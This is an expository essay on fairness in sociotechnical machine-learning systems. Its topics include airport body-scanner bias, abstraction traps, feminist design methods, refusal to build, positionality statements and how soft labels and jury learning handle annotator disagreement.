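**One model serves many settings.** The Rangoli team could design a phonebook around the habits of people in two villages, whereas Leidos supplied one algorithm for hundreds of airports. Canada's screening authority then tried that algorithm in Calgary, according to Xtra Magazine's *Calgary Airport trials first gender-neutral security screenings in Canada*. A manager in Detroit can retrain her staff but presumably can't adjust the software to suit local passengers.

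**The designer rarely meets the people affected.** TSA has a route for complaints, and more than 400 organisations belong to its Disability and Multicultural Coalition. The agency credited the new scanner to "close partnership with community stakeholders", but four of the seven organisations that GAO interviewed before the upgrade said TSA had made no meaningful changes on their long-standing concerns. A passenger's objection has to pass through an advocacy group and a government agency before it reaches an engineer at Leidos, and each can plausibly say that someone else made the decision.

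These are differences of degree. Many interfaces also serve millions of people their designers never meet, and tax software has hidden assumptions too. Models are harder to redesign because the six differences usually occur together, so fixing one exposes another.

### The abstraction traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) described much of this problem early on. Computer scientists learn abstraction in their first course, where they describe a program only by its inputs and outputs so that they can reuse it elsewhere. Selbst and his co-authors argue that fairness is a property of a whole social system, such as a court, and that researchers who look for it in the software alone make a category error. They name five traps that follow from this error.

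Researchers fall into the framing trap when they leave out part of the system that produces the outcome. For example, a tool that scores defendants' risk may come with a guarantee that racial disparity will stay below a certain figure if the court uses specified thresholds. The guarantee may no longer hold if the judge follows the scores only some of the time. Likewise, a scanner's false alarm rate does not measure whether an officer shouts across the checkpoint.

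The portability trap is reusing a tool in a social setting it doesn't fit. Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.

The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but may legally fire the same person for another reason. The outcome is the same, so measuring outcomes alone can't distinguish the legal firing from the illegal one.

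The ripple effect trap is ignoring how a technology changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous. A representative of the Sikh Coalition told Congress in 2019 that other passengers at airports keep seeing turbans set off a supposedly neutral machine, which reinforces the stereotype that Sikhs are a threat.

The last is the solutionism trap, in which developers start from the technology and so never ask whether they should build it.

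As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues suggest that developers include at least one social element in whatever they evaluate. TSA could, for instance, judge the scanner and the pat-down together. This seems right, but it doesn't tell developers which element to pick, and Selbst and colleagues argue from earlier case studies without testing whether teams that avoid the traps build fairer systems. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) goes a little further by separating four levels: the algorithm, its daily operation, the organisation and the surrounding institutions. It also connects the traps to positionality. A data scientist and a caseworker at the same employment office see different parts of its system, so each leaves different things out when describing it. The researchers applied their framework to the tender for a job recommender. This shows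 that the framework can find omissions in a document, but not that using it would have led anyone to buy a better system.

### What general-purpose language models change

Selbst and colleagues wrote about models that developers trained for one task at a time, but companies sell foundation models for use in many tasks and settings. The company that trains a foundation model can't know whether a customer will use it to moderate comments in Leeds or to write a quiz about contraception, so it can't test the model with the people who will act on its output or read it.

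The customer can now supply some of that context, however, and much more easily than before. If the newspaper's editors learn that their filter hides comments that quote abuse to complain about it, with the small classifier they would have to relabel comments and retrain it. With a language model, they can add a sentence to the instructions to leave such comments up. Selbst and colleagues warned that "code calcifies", meaning that software fixes a definition that people may still be arguing about. Editors can revise a written instruction every week, and they don't have to express it mathematically.

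But an instruction is another input to a trained model. The editors still have to decide what counts as a failure and check whether the instruction works on hundreds of real comments, including sarcastic ones and those in dialect. They may need to check again when the supplier updates the model. An empty chat box also reveals even less about the system than the scanner did, since Costanza-Chock could at least tell from the scanner's two buttons that it recognised two genders.

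### Where models are easier to change

Models are, however, easier to test at scale than interfaces. To find out whether a phone menu confuses older people, a researcher has to recruit some and watch them use it. A developer with access to a model can run it on 100,000 stored examples overnight, then change one detail in each and run the model again. TSA's contractor could in principle process the same scans under both the blue and pink settings and count how many people neither setting would clear.

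Developers can also correct every copy of a model at once, whereas Whirlpool could not send new software to a washing machine that was tearing saris. Leidos got the contract to upgrade TSA's whole fleet of body scanners in February 2023, and TSA finished the installation that June. A change to the screen alone would hardly have reduced pat-downs as much as the new algorithm did. Sherman reported that, in preliminary results from 20 airports, 25 to 27 per cent of passengers received a pat-down with the new algorithm, compared with about 52 per cent in the 2022 assessment.

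It is a large improvement, but it may not have reached the people whose complaints prompted it. The figures cover all passengers, and an average can fall a long way while a small group sees no benefit, as the example of 1 passenger in 200 shows. The airports in TSA's sample also vary from year to year. In October 2023 GAO was still waiting for data that might show who was being stopped. TSA could get at least part of the answer without keeping a list of anyone's gender. It could pay volunteers, including transgender people, Sikhs in turbans and Black women with braids, to walk through the old scanner and the new one, and count the yellow blocks.

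## Choosing the problem and deciding whether to build

Counting yellow blocks would help TSA improve its scanners, but it would not help anyone decide whether airports should scan passengers' bodies at all. People make such decisions at the start of a project, often without noticing, when they turn a complaint into a task for a machine. The newspaper's editors made one when they decided to classify comments. Weinberg's *Rethinking Fairness* surveys objections to technical work on fair machine learning from scholars in fields from philosophy to anthropology, and lists problem formulation as one of nine recurring themes. Language models make it easier to skip the question of whether to build a system, because nobody has to approve a budget for labels first.

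### The Critical Tools workshops

Goda Klumbytė and Claude Draude of the University of Kassel, with the HCI researcher Alex Taylor, tried to slow this stage down. Their 2021 workshops, called Critical Tools for Machine Learning, used four concepts from feminist theory as methods: situating, figuring, diffracting and critical fabulation. University of Kassel's *CritML Workshop at CHItaly 2021* describes the plan for a short version, a four-hour online session attached to an Italian HCI conference. The organisers would introduce the four concepts and the standard steps in machine-learning design. Each small group would then choose a concept, work out where to intervene on a flowchart of those steps, and apply the concept to an imaginary system.

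The organisers wanted computer scientists and social scientists who were already interested in critical computing. Such participants probably need little persuading that design is political, so the workshops can't show how an ordinary product team would respond to the methods. The organisers also didn't set out to recruit people the systems would affect.

Situating is an exercise in situated knowledge that also draws on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's work on Black feminist thought. Participants asked whom they felt accountable to, and examined their discipline's standpoint as well as their own. An engineer at the newspaper might notice that her training leads her to see an archive of comments as a classification problem. If she decides that she is accountable to readers who stopped commenting, she will have to look outside the archive.

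Figuring starts from the figuration, a conceptual figure that people use to think about power and history. The best-known example is Haraway's cyborg, a mixture of human and machine that she used to question whether the two are separate. Designers already use personas, which are invented typical users such as "Margaret, 58, who reads the football reports". *Re-Imagining HCI* (2020) explains that a figuration, unlike a persona, always includes a historical and a political dimension, an account of unequal power, and accounts of the people concerned. A figuration need not be human, so designers can make one of the system itself. In the workshops, participants used figurations to reveal the cultural, social and material structure of machine-learning systems.

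At the newspaper, the obvious figure is the troll, someone who is abusive for fun. A filter suits that figure because it removes one person's bad behaviour at a time. An editor who traced where the trolls came from might discover that the newspaper had spent years writing headlines to provoke them, because angry readers view more pages. She would then have to ask what assumptions about people are built into the filter, and who benefits from them.

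In physics, diffraction describes how two sets of waves, when they meet, strengthen each other in some places and cancel out in others. Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist theorist, proposed reading bodies of thought through one another in the same way, and did so with feminist theory and quantum physics. Workshop participants compared the system they were designing with its surroundings, including institutions, technical traditions and cultural norms, and examined the rationale on which it would operate. The newspaper's engineer could compare her training objective with the advertising department's targets. If she is removing abuse while her colleagues are rewarded for the arguments that produce it, improving the classifier will achieve little. The comparison is useful, though a good systems analyst might have found the same conflict without Barad's theory.

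Critical fabulation is the historian Saidiya Hartman's way of working with archives of the transatlantic slave trade, which leave out the voices of the enslaved. She combines research with storytelling to show what might have happened, while making clear that the story can't recover what is lost. Participants wrote and analysed narratives from several perspectives. Klumbytė and colleagues see this as a counter to the "I-methodology", the habit of designing for oneself and assuming that everyone else is similar. The newspaper's team could write about a councillor whose last comment in the archive appears just below a threat. The team would then ask why the councillor's comments stop there, which counting the archived comments would not reveal.

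Participants designed speculative systems, and the evidence about what they learned comes from the organisers. Klumbytė and colleagues report that situating made participants reflect on accountability and that fabulation opened their designs to marginalised perspectives. They do not follow any design from first idea to revision, so it's hard to tell which decisions changed. They also attribute the shift from fairness towards justice to the feminist concepts themselves, not just to the workshop format. This could well be true. To test it, someone would have to run a second group with the same facilitators and number of days but ordinary brainstorming prompts, then have judges compare the designs without knowing which group made them.

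### Translation and transposition

In 2021 the organisers said they wanted to "translate" feminist insights into approaches to design. By 2023 Klumbytė and colleagues preferred "transposition", a musical term they take from the philosopher Rosi Braidotti. They argue that a method remains tied and responsible to the setting where it was created, so anyone adapting it for computer science has to do so creatively, without losing its "critical charge and potential". They tried to do this by building exercises around the concepts and leaving participants room to interpret them.

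The danger that Klumbytė and colleagues have in mind is real. Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, cite warnings by Edward Said and Gudrun-Axeli Knapp that theories can lose their meaning when scholars move them between fields. They think this is happening to intersectionality, which activists developed to change institutions and which fairness researchers often reduce to comparing results across subgroups. *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (2025) makes a similar criticism. A musician who transposes a tune moves every note by the same interval, and anyone can hear whether it is still the same tune. Klumbytė and colleagues compare moving a concept to transposing music, but they offer no equivalent way to check whether the concept is still the same.

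One possible check is whether the exercise can still lead to a conclusion that is awkward for the people running it. Situating fails if the engineer lists her identities and then builds what she had already planned. Figuring fails if the troll becomes a persona with a name and a stock photograph, because a persona gives nobody a reason to look at the headlines. Fabulation is the hardest to transfer. Hartman had to imagine because the people she wrote about were dead and others had written the records. The councillor is alive and the team can call her, so inventing her thoughts instead lacks Hartman's reason for storytelling. It also means speaking on the councillor's behalf, which Haraway warned against.

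By this standard, the plan for the Italian session had a weakness. Every group was to apply its concept to a scenario about designing a machine-learning system, so a group that concluded the system shouldn't be built would not have completed the exercise.

### What speculative systems can't test

The most serious limit is that nobody deployed any of these systems. The designers had no client deadlines, no archive with missing dates, and no user complaints. Teams usually drop their good intentions because of such pressures, so a method that works without them may fail under them. In *Social dreaming together*, Gil Farias, Bendor and van Eekelen note that many people see speculative design as an elitist practice confined to art and academia, although a wider range of people now take part. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* describes a project that used feminist methods from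 the start to design working tools for activists who record feminicides. Some activists in this field question whether AI belongs in their work.

Other people have tried to make the concepts easier to learn without a workshop. The Intersectional AI Toolkit is a collection of zines (small home-made magazines) for artists, activists and engineers. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, it includes strategy flashcards, a glossary and a guide for people sceptical of intersectionality. Most developers are more likely to read a short zine than Barad. But people can easily use the flashcards without engaging with the politics behind them, so the concepts can lose content here too.

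### Refusal as a design outcome

Some feminist scholars treat refusal as a legitimate outcome of design, whereas most guides to responsible design assume that the team will eventually build something. The best-known statement of this position is the Feminist Data Manifest-No, which Marika Cifor, Patricia Garcia and eight other scholars published in 2019. They pair each refusal with a commitment. In the first pair, they refuse to assume that the risks of data are the same for everyone, and commit to acknowledging that past violence and exploitation have left some communities more vulnerable. They want people to use data differently, but don't ask everyone to stop using it. The Manifest-No is a declaration of principles, so a team with a particular project would still have to work out whether to go ahead.

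In *Data Refusal From Below*, Jonathan Zong and J. Nathan Matias consider refusal from the perspective of the people whose data is collected. They ask whose interests a refusal serves, whether it prevents harm or responds to it, how much change it makes possible, and who bears the consequences. That last question is easy to overlook. A claimant who won't give her data to a welfare office may lose the money she needs for rent, which is a more serious loss than the contract a designer may lose by turning down a project.

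Mirsch and colleagues argue that "principled non-deployment" may sometimes be necessary. They offer ten minimal requirements for an intersectional approach to fairness, including that developers map structures of power and check a system's purpose against its context and effects. The tenth is to recognise what algorithms could do for intersectional aims, so they don't oppose machine learning as such. One of their examples shows why a better model is sometimes the wrong remedy. Some Black women may never apply for certain jobs because people have so often questioned their competence. A developer could make a hiring model shortlist every group of applicants at the same rate and still do nothing for these women.

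Developers have a clearer reason to stop when they can't find out whether a system is safe for the people most at risk. Cava Lab's *Understanding unwarranted variations in emergency care* (2023) suggests that machine learning may not suit some uses if the data cannot sufficiently represent marginalised groups. Suppose a hospital tests a model that predicts which emergency patients need a bed. In one small group, 40 patients needed a bed and the model missed 8 of them. That is a miss rate of 20 per cent, but with so few patients the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 35 per cent. If the model misses 15 per cent of all other patients who needed a bed, the hospital can't tell whether it is more or less dangerous for this group.

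That uncertainty doesn't settle whether to deploy the model, because without it the same patients depend on the judgement of doctors, whose miss rate for 40 people is just as uncertain. If the doctors are worse, not deploying the model also harms patients. There are still two reasons to put the burden of proof on the model. Different doctors make different mistakes, whereas a model repeats the same mistake in every similar case. Patients can also argue with a doctor. Neither reason would justify withholding a model that was clearly better for the group.

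### The objection that someone else will build it

Critics of refusal say it leaves the field to less careful builders. Facial recognition is a good example. In June 2020, IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company had stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its system the same week. Clearview AI, which had built its database by copying photographs from the web without asking the people in them, kept selling to police.

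One reply is that a careful company lends the product respectability, and that its engineers may make a harmful practice cheaper and more accurate. Another is that refusal can be part of a campaign for rules that bind everybody. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the web or from security cameras. IBM could not have achieved that by withdrawing quietly, and it would be hard to show that its public withdrawal contributed much. A third reply is that the objection assumes the careful builder would make a better system. The Critical Tools workshops provide no evidence of that, since nobody built anything.

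The objection is strongest against suppliers whose customers can go elsewhere, and much weaker against the organisation that would use the system. If the newspaper decides not to filter its comments automatically, no rival can install a filter on its website. Hospitals, schools and welfare offices are in the same position, as are people who hold data that nobody else has. An engineer at a supplier has less power to stop the system from being built, and may do more good by staying and arguing for changes, provided she has decided beforehand what would make her leave.

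### The newspaper decides

Suppose the local newspaper receives 100 comments a day, and the classifier has achieved 80 per cent precision and 72 per cent recall in the editors' tests. Before using it, the editors ring some of the people who stopped commenting. If most of them left because strangers used their real names to track them down, allowing pseudonyms would help more than a filter. If most left because of abusive comments, the editors need a way to remove the abuse and can compare the filter with a human moderator.

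Based on the test figures, the filter would hide 18 harmless comments in every 1,000 and leave 28 abusive ones up, or about 660 and 1,020 a year. A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each comment could read each day's comments in 50 minutes. She can recognise a reader who is quoting abuse in order to complain about it, and she can tell the editors which headlines cause trouble. The editors should therefore stop the project and hire a moderator. She would make mistakes too, so they should let commenters appeal to someone else, and they should pay her properly because she would have to read about ten abusive comments a day.

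A national newspaper with 20,000 comments a day would reach a different answer. Reading everything would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 moderators working eight-hour shifts. If the newspaper used the classifier only to choose which comments a person reads before publication, it would pick out 1,800 a day. That is 15 hours of reading, which two moderators could cover. In this changed system, the model delays comments but never rejects them. At the same error rates, about 560 abusive comments a day would still get through, so readers would need a way to report them. The editors should also agree before launch on when they would switch the classifier off, for instance if moderators find that more than a third of the comments it holds back are harmless.

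## Reflexivity by researchers and developers

Once the national newspaper has decided to build its classifier, its developers still have to choose which comments to collect, which to discard and how to evaluate the result. Feminist scholars ask them to examine how their own position affects those choices. The engineer with the online welfare form did this when she removed questions that had only seemed obvious to her, and she could have done it without telling anyone about her degree. In computing research, authors often describe themselves in a paragraph without changing their method.

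### The QUINTA framework

Alicia Boyd's *QUINTA* (2025), short for Quantitative Intersectional Data, gives data scientists a procedure for questioning their methods. Its three tenets are phrased as questions. Researchers ask who is in the data and who is missing (user inclusion), how statistics and machine learning embed and amplify inequality (methods), and what their own position is in relation to the data. Boyd adapted the approach from the psychologist Elizabeth Cole, who wrote questions to help other psychologists notice what their research left out.

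Researchers ask all three questions at each of six stages, and repeat the stages until they find a suitable method. The questions and stages form a grid of 18 cells, some containing several more specific questions.

Boyd demonstrates the framework on #metoo. The activist Tarana Burke started "me too" in 2006 to support women of colour. A tweet by the actor Alyssa Milano went viral on 15 October 2017, and the popular story became that the movement began that day. Researchers who studied the hashtag focused mostly on Milano and on white women in Hollywood. Boyd wanted to find the survivors they had missed.

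| Stage | One of the questions | What Boyd did |
|---|---|---|
| Task design | Why are you doing this research, and how do you benefit? | Planned two networks of hashtags, one made in the usual way and one meant to reveal small communities |
| Data collection | Do your sources make unequal visibility worse? | Started from Burke's and Milano's accounts and followed mentions, instead of sampling tweets at random |
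| Cleaning | Whom do you silence by cleaning the data, and how can you fix it? | Kept only tweets in English, and named the groups this excluded |
| Exploration | Are your measures adequate? | Ran two different algorithms for finding communities, because counts of retweets and likes favour large ones |
| Modelling | Why is this the best model? | Deleted the hashtag #metoo from one network |
| Interpretation | Do you treat the findings as everyone's experience? | Reported that Indigenous communities in the United States were missing |

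In a hashtag network, each point is a hashtag and lines join hashtags that people use together. Analysts usually make the network readable by deleting the points with the fewest lines, which are the rarer hashtags. Boyd made one version of her #metoo network that way. For the other, she kept the rare hashtags and deleted the largest point, #metoo itself. This deletion made the most difference. The number of lines fell from 83 to 65 and many hashtags no longer had any, but smaller conversations became visible under tags such as #metooblackchurch, #metooqueer and #metoodisabled. The version made the usual way mostly reflected what the mass media were already covering.

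Boyd's study is a good demonstration that a routine step in preparing data can decide who appears in the findings. It is weaker evidence that reflexivity produced the better network. An account had to use #metoo to enter the sample, so that hashtag would have many connections and reveal little about how the others group together. An analyst with no interest in feminism might have deleted it for that reason. Boyd also judged the networks partly by how many variants of #metoo they contained, which favored the one she made to find variants. A hashtag also does not identify the people who use it. Some tweets tagged #metoomuslim may come from Muslim survivors and others from people attacking Muslims, and someone would have to read them to find out.

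The cleaning stage went less well. Boyd's questions prompted her to record that keeping only English text silenced East Asian voices in particular, and probably some Spanish speakers in the United States. But she found no way to include them, and a colleague who read Japanese would have helped more than further reflection.

Boyd's answer about personal benefit is also incomplete. She writes that her benefit is the same as her motivation, to put marginalised voices back at the centre of research on #metoo, but she doesn't mention that the study was her doctoral dissertation. If a researcher this careful can overlook such an ordinary interest, others will too. Harding thought people need to start from lives outside their own community to find its blind spots. Boyd designed QUINTA for individuals or teams working without the community they study, partly because many of them lack the resources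 to involve it. She warns that QUINTA could become a "fig leaf" if they don't engage with it conscientiously.

### Developers' positions and identity categories

Other researchers have studied how developers' positions affect products, especially in computer vision, the branch of computing that interprets images. Many computer vision products sort people into categories, such as gender, that someone has to define. Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024) interviewed technology workers about this for *Products of Positionality* and argue that the workers' own positions shape how products define identity.

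Suppose an engineer at a clothing retailer wants software that tags photographs by style. One of her labels is "formal wear", which she illustrates with suits and evening gowns, thinking of the weddings she has been to. A silk sari then ends up under "traditional" or "other", although its owner bought it for a wedding.

The engineer will probably hire other people to apply her list. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, interviewed and observed workers who collect and label images for clients. Clients often treat them almost as parts of a computer, and expect them to be fast and objective. The researchers found gaps between the workers' views and the clients' instructions. A worker who sees that a category is wrong may have to use it anyway, and the engineer won't hear about the problem unless she asks.

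Interviews like these show how people understand their choices, but not how the product would have differed if somebody else had designed it, so it is hard to know how large the effect is.

Developers who notice such problems may find that colleagues discount them. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, including researchers, developers and activists, and found that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it relied on automation and numbers. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), people who spoke from their own experience had more trouble getting colleagues to see their claims as legitimate. Women and other minoritised groups fill a disproportionate share of ethics roles, and workplaces already tend to undervalue what they know. An engineer who says that a category would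 insult her mother is therefore at a disadvantage against one with a table of error rates, even if she noticed the problem first. A company that wants reflexive engineers has to be willing to delay a release while somebody investigates a remark like hers.

### Positionality statements

The most visible form of reflexivity is the positionality statement, a passage in which authors describe their own positionality. In 2024 the organisers of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, recommended that authors include one, and many more did. *Disclosure without Engagement* (Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, 2025) analysed every statement in the conference's papers from 2018 to 2024. Some were thoughtful, but authors often disclosed their identities without discussing how these had affected the research, and some used identity to excuse their choices of method.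 Authors also gave little thought to how working for a technology company might affect their research. This is a serious omission, because an employer can reward or punish particular conclusions.

*WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) includes a statement that only discloses its authors' backgrounds. The paper analyses 416 papers from the same conference to see how far their studies rely on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Its authors write that they are men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy, based in the United Kingdom, with backgrounds in fields from privacy to urbanism. Nationality is clearly relevant to such a study, but they name no decision that theirs affected. The statement in *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), a study of labour organisers in American technology companies, goes further. Some of its authors used to work in the industry, and they write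 that being academics probably influenced who agreed to speak to them and what those people shared. They do not say whether the organisers told them more or less as a result.

Singh, Dechant and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, reviewed 11 years of papers from CHI, the main HCI conference, and surveyed 75 researchers. They found that people often see positionality statements as a box-ticking exercise, and that authors seldom discuss how their position influenced the research.

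Software engineering researchers rarely use positionality statements. In *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2024), de Sousa, de Souza Santos and Gama searched 131 studies of diversity in their field and did not find the word "positionality" in any of them. They did find one team that explained how it had dealt with its own assumptions. The researchers were Black men and women studying Black women in computing, and they deliberately kept the interviews that diverged from their own experience. Readers learn much more about the study from this explanation than they would from the researchers' identities alone.

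### The dispute over statements

Savolainen and colleagues (2023), in *Positionality and Its Problems*, argue that scholars should avoid positionality statements. They think a credible statement is impossible, because the position that limits an author's research also limits her account of that position. They also consider statements unnecessary, since scientists reduce bias by searching for truth collectively, whatever their individual biographies. They think statements do harm too, because asking scholars to disclose who they are undermines the norms that keep research impartial. They would instead protect scholars' freedom in what they bring to research, while insisting on transparent and rigorous methods.

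The argument from impossibility would also rule out discussing a paper's limitations, because an author's blind spots limit her account of the weaknesses in her experiment too. Yet nobody concludes that papers should stop discussing their limitations. Boyd's answer about her motives is incomplete but still informative.

Harding points out that when scientists check one another's work, they miss the beliefs they all share, which partly answers the question of whether positionality statements are necessary. This is a good reason to want people with different lives in a field, but a weaker reason to want a statement in every paper, because a belief that everyone shares probably won't occur to the person writing the statement.

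The worry about impartiality is partly practical, because many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. De Sousa and colleagues found that this discourages software engineers from describing themselves. Authors can add a statement about themselves after acceptance, but that protects them only from reviewers. Schroeder and colleagues fear that readers who see an identity with no explanation will use stereotypes to guess what the author thinks.

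The psychologists Pownall and Cordoba, in *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, defend positionality statements even for quantitative work, though they too dislike the checklist version. *The Retreat to Positionality Statements*, published in *Theory & Psychology* in May 2026, disputes the assumptions behind asking authors to disclose personal characteristics.

Some of the strongest criticism comes from scholars who also reject the idea of neutral research. In *Positionality Statements as a Function of Coloniality*, Gani and Khan (2024) write about international relations, where declaring one's position has become common. They argue that a white researcher who publicly confesses her privilege over people of colour restates the hierarchy and may strengthen it. The confession keeps attention on her, relieves her guilt, and can also reassert her authority, particularly over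 women of colour. If a paper on face recognition acknowledges that its authors are privileged white engineers but tests the system on the same photographs everyone else uses, the statement makes them look scrupulous without helping the Black women whose faces the system misreads.

Gani and Khan draw on autoethnography and on the experiences of people of colour, and report that women of colour responded strongly when the two presented their argument. This is suitable evidence of how people can react to a confession that is about them, but not of how often they react that way. Gani and Khan criticise only declarations, and they support reflexivity about practice, such as examining how governments might use research to justify harmful policies. They disagree with Savolainen's team about whether research can be impartial, but both groups want authors to scrutinise what they do more than who they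 are.

Disclosing identity is also riskier for some authors than for others. The HCI researchers Liang, Munson and Kientz argued that authors need not include their identities. Sannon and Forte (2022), in *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups*, agree, because disclosure may disproportionately harm marginalised researchers. A gay researcher who does fieldwork in a country where homosexuality is a crime, for example, may lose far more by stating their sexuality than a straight researcher would, and can't undo the disclosure once people have read the paper. *Positionality practices and dimensions of impact on equity research*, a paper from engineering education, similarly observes that researchers whose identities are relatively hidden have more to consider before deciding how open to be.

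Making statements voluntary helps somewhat. The University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief* encourages disclosure but lets scholars choose how much to reveal, and a team can describe itself collectively. On a paper with two authors, though, a collective description hides very little. Readers may also draw conclusions from an author's silence if nearly everyone else discloses.

### Active reflexivity

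In *Toward Active Reflexivity*, the political scientists Soedirgo and Glas (2020) argue that researchers should reflect while they can still make changes. Researchers should keep asking what their position is and how other people read it, and then question the assumptions in their answers. Soedirgo and Glas recommend writing down these assumptions from the start, recording expectations before each interview and updating the record afterwards, involving other people in the process, and publishing this work with the findings.

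They learned this from their own mistakes. Glas, a young white Canadian, had found officials at the Association of Southeast Asian Nations friendly and generous with their time, and he assumed being an outsider would help him at the African Union too. He contacted 30 embassies, but only four replied directly and none agreed to a meeting. Officials working alongside the African Union told him his assumptions were wrong, so he stopped sending cold emails and relied on personal introductions.

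Soedirgo studied hostility towards the Ahmadiyah, a religious minority of less than 1 per cent of Indonesia's population. As a Christian, she expected Sunni Muslims who had taken part in it to see her as an outsider and hide their reasons. When they told her they had mobilised because Ahmadis insisted on being called Muslims, she dismissed this as blaming the victims. After long reflection, she realised that it helped explain why such a small group seemed threatening. Her research assistant then pointed out that interviewees probably saw her as young and therefore naive, which she had also missed.

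In these cases, reflexivity changed whom researchers approached and what they concluded. The cases also weaken the claim that nobody can give a credible account of their own position. Glas corrected his account on the evidence that 30 embassies would not see him, and Soedirgo corrected hers partly by asking someone else.

Developers would have to adapt the method, because many of them never meet the people in their data. A developer at the newspaper could write down, before launch, which comments she expects the filter to delay by mistake. Suppose she expects these to be sarcastic comments, but the moderators find that most are in dialect. She has learned about her own assumptions as well as the filter, and she can collect more comments in dialect before training the next version.

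### Recording a changed decision

Boyd published both a positionality statement and a record of her decision to delete #metoo from her network. In the statement she writes that she is a person of colour, trained mainly as a computer scientist, who has also studied Black feminist theory and lives in the United States. A reader might guess from this why she looked beyond Milano, but could not work out that she had deleted the hashtag.

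Her account of the deletion is more useful. She explains that analysts usually delete rare hashtags and that doing so would have removed the communities she was looking for. She then describes what happened when she deleted the largest hashtag instead. Readers can follow this reasoning without knowing anything about Boyd, and can say where it goes wrong if they disagree. She also revealed nothing personal by publishing it. Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, similarly want data scientists to recognise and disclose their discretionary choices.

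Authors could therefore begin with the decisions they changed as a result of reflection, and mention their identities only where doing so helps explain a decision. A team that had changed nothing would have to say so, and readers would learn more from that than from a list of nationalities.

Researchers do not yet know whether reflexive questions change what developers build. Boyd demonstrated her framework on her own project, Soedirgo and Glas described their own fieldwork, and the reviews of positionality statements examined what authors wrote. None of these studies compared developers who answered such questions with similar developers who did not. In 2025 Schroeder and colleagues called for researchers to test whether interventions meant to encourage reflexivity are effective.

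A fair test would give every team the same data and the same task. Half the teams would get Boyd's questions and half would get an ordinary quality checklist of the same length, since any pause for thought might help. If 20 per cent of teams with the ordinary checklist would change how they collect data, and 50 per cent of teams with Boyd's questions would, researchers would need about 40 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Few universities could recruit 80 teams of working developers, but a large technology company could. The company should also test the finished systems on the people they are meant to serve, and record the hours each team spends, because Boyd acknowledges that some projects may not have time for reflexivity.

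## How annotators' social positions enter the labels

A developer who questions her own assumptions still usually gets her labels from other people. Suppose ten annotators read a comment on the newspaper's website. Seven label it "not harmful". The other three, who belong to the group the comment is about, label it "harmful". The developer has to turn these ten judgements into training data for a classifier.

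### What majority vote and soft labels keep

If she uses majority vote, she records the comment as not harmful, just as she would if all ten had agreed. Training then pushes $p$, the classifier's probability that the comment is harmful, towards 0.

She could instead use a soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose "harmful", here 0.3. The loss becomes

$$-0.3\log p - 0.7\log(1-p)$$

and it is lowest when $p$ is 0.3, so the classifier learns that people disagree about comments like this one. Entropy measures how much they disagree:

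$$H = -0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.7\log_2 0.7 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

With two possible labels, entropy is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 bit when the annotators split evenly.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained classifiers both ways on three datasets: ambiguous photographs, texts rated for politeness, and pairs of sentences where annotators judged whether one followed from the other. Soft labels gave higher accuracy on the sentence pairs (55.3 per cent against 51.8) and about the same accuracy on the other two. They also brought predictions closer to the spread of annotators' answers. The researchers reported an average improvement of 32 per cent on this measure, but their figures for the three datasets give improvements of 32, 16 and 13 per cent, an average of about 20. A developer who already has several labels for each comment therefore has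 little reason to discard them.

But the soft label doesn't record who the three dissenters were or why they objected. It would also be 0.3 if three annotators had misread the comment, and the entropy would still be 0.88 bits if seven had found the comment harmful and three had not. The soft label also depends on whom the company hired, and would be 0.5 if five of the ten annotators had come from the targeted group and judged as the three did. If the newspaper hides only comments that score above 0.5, this comment stays up whichever kind of label the developer used.

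Averages can be even less informative. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for models that learn from disagreement. In one of its examples, four annotators rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?", on a scale from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average of 1.25 would mean that the questions are slightly similar, which none of the four annotators thought.

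*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, calls majority vote "a site of discrimination". That seems fair when the outvoted annotators belong to the group a comment is about, but not when annotators are deciding whether a photograph shows a cat. Real groups are also less united than the three annotators in the example. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on slurs reclaimed by members of a targeted group, stresses that attitudes to these slurs vary within the group. A developer who hires one gay annotator therefore can't assume that person's labels represent the views of gay readers in general.

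### Predicting individual annotators

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, argue that anyone who has to act on a disagreement needs to know who disagrees and why. Their model predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies the makeup of a jury of twelve, for example by reserving six seats for women. The software fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with other matching annotators and takes the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. If everyone in the targeted group would call a comment harmful and nobody else would, a jury with four members of the group would leave it up and a jury with seven would remove it.

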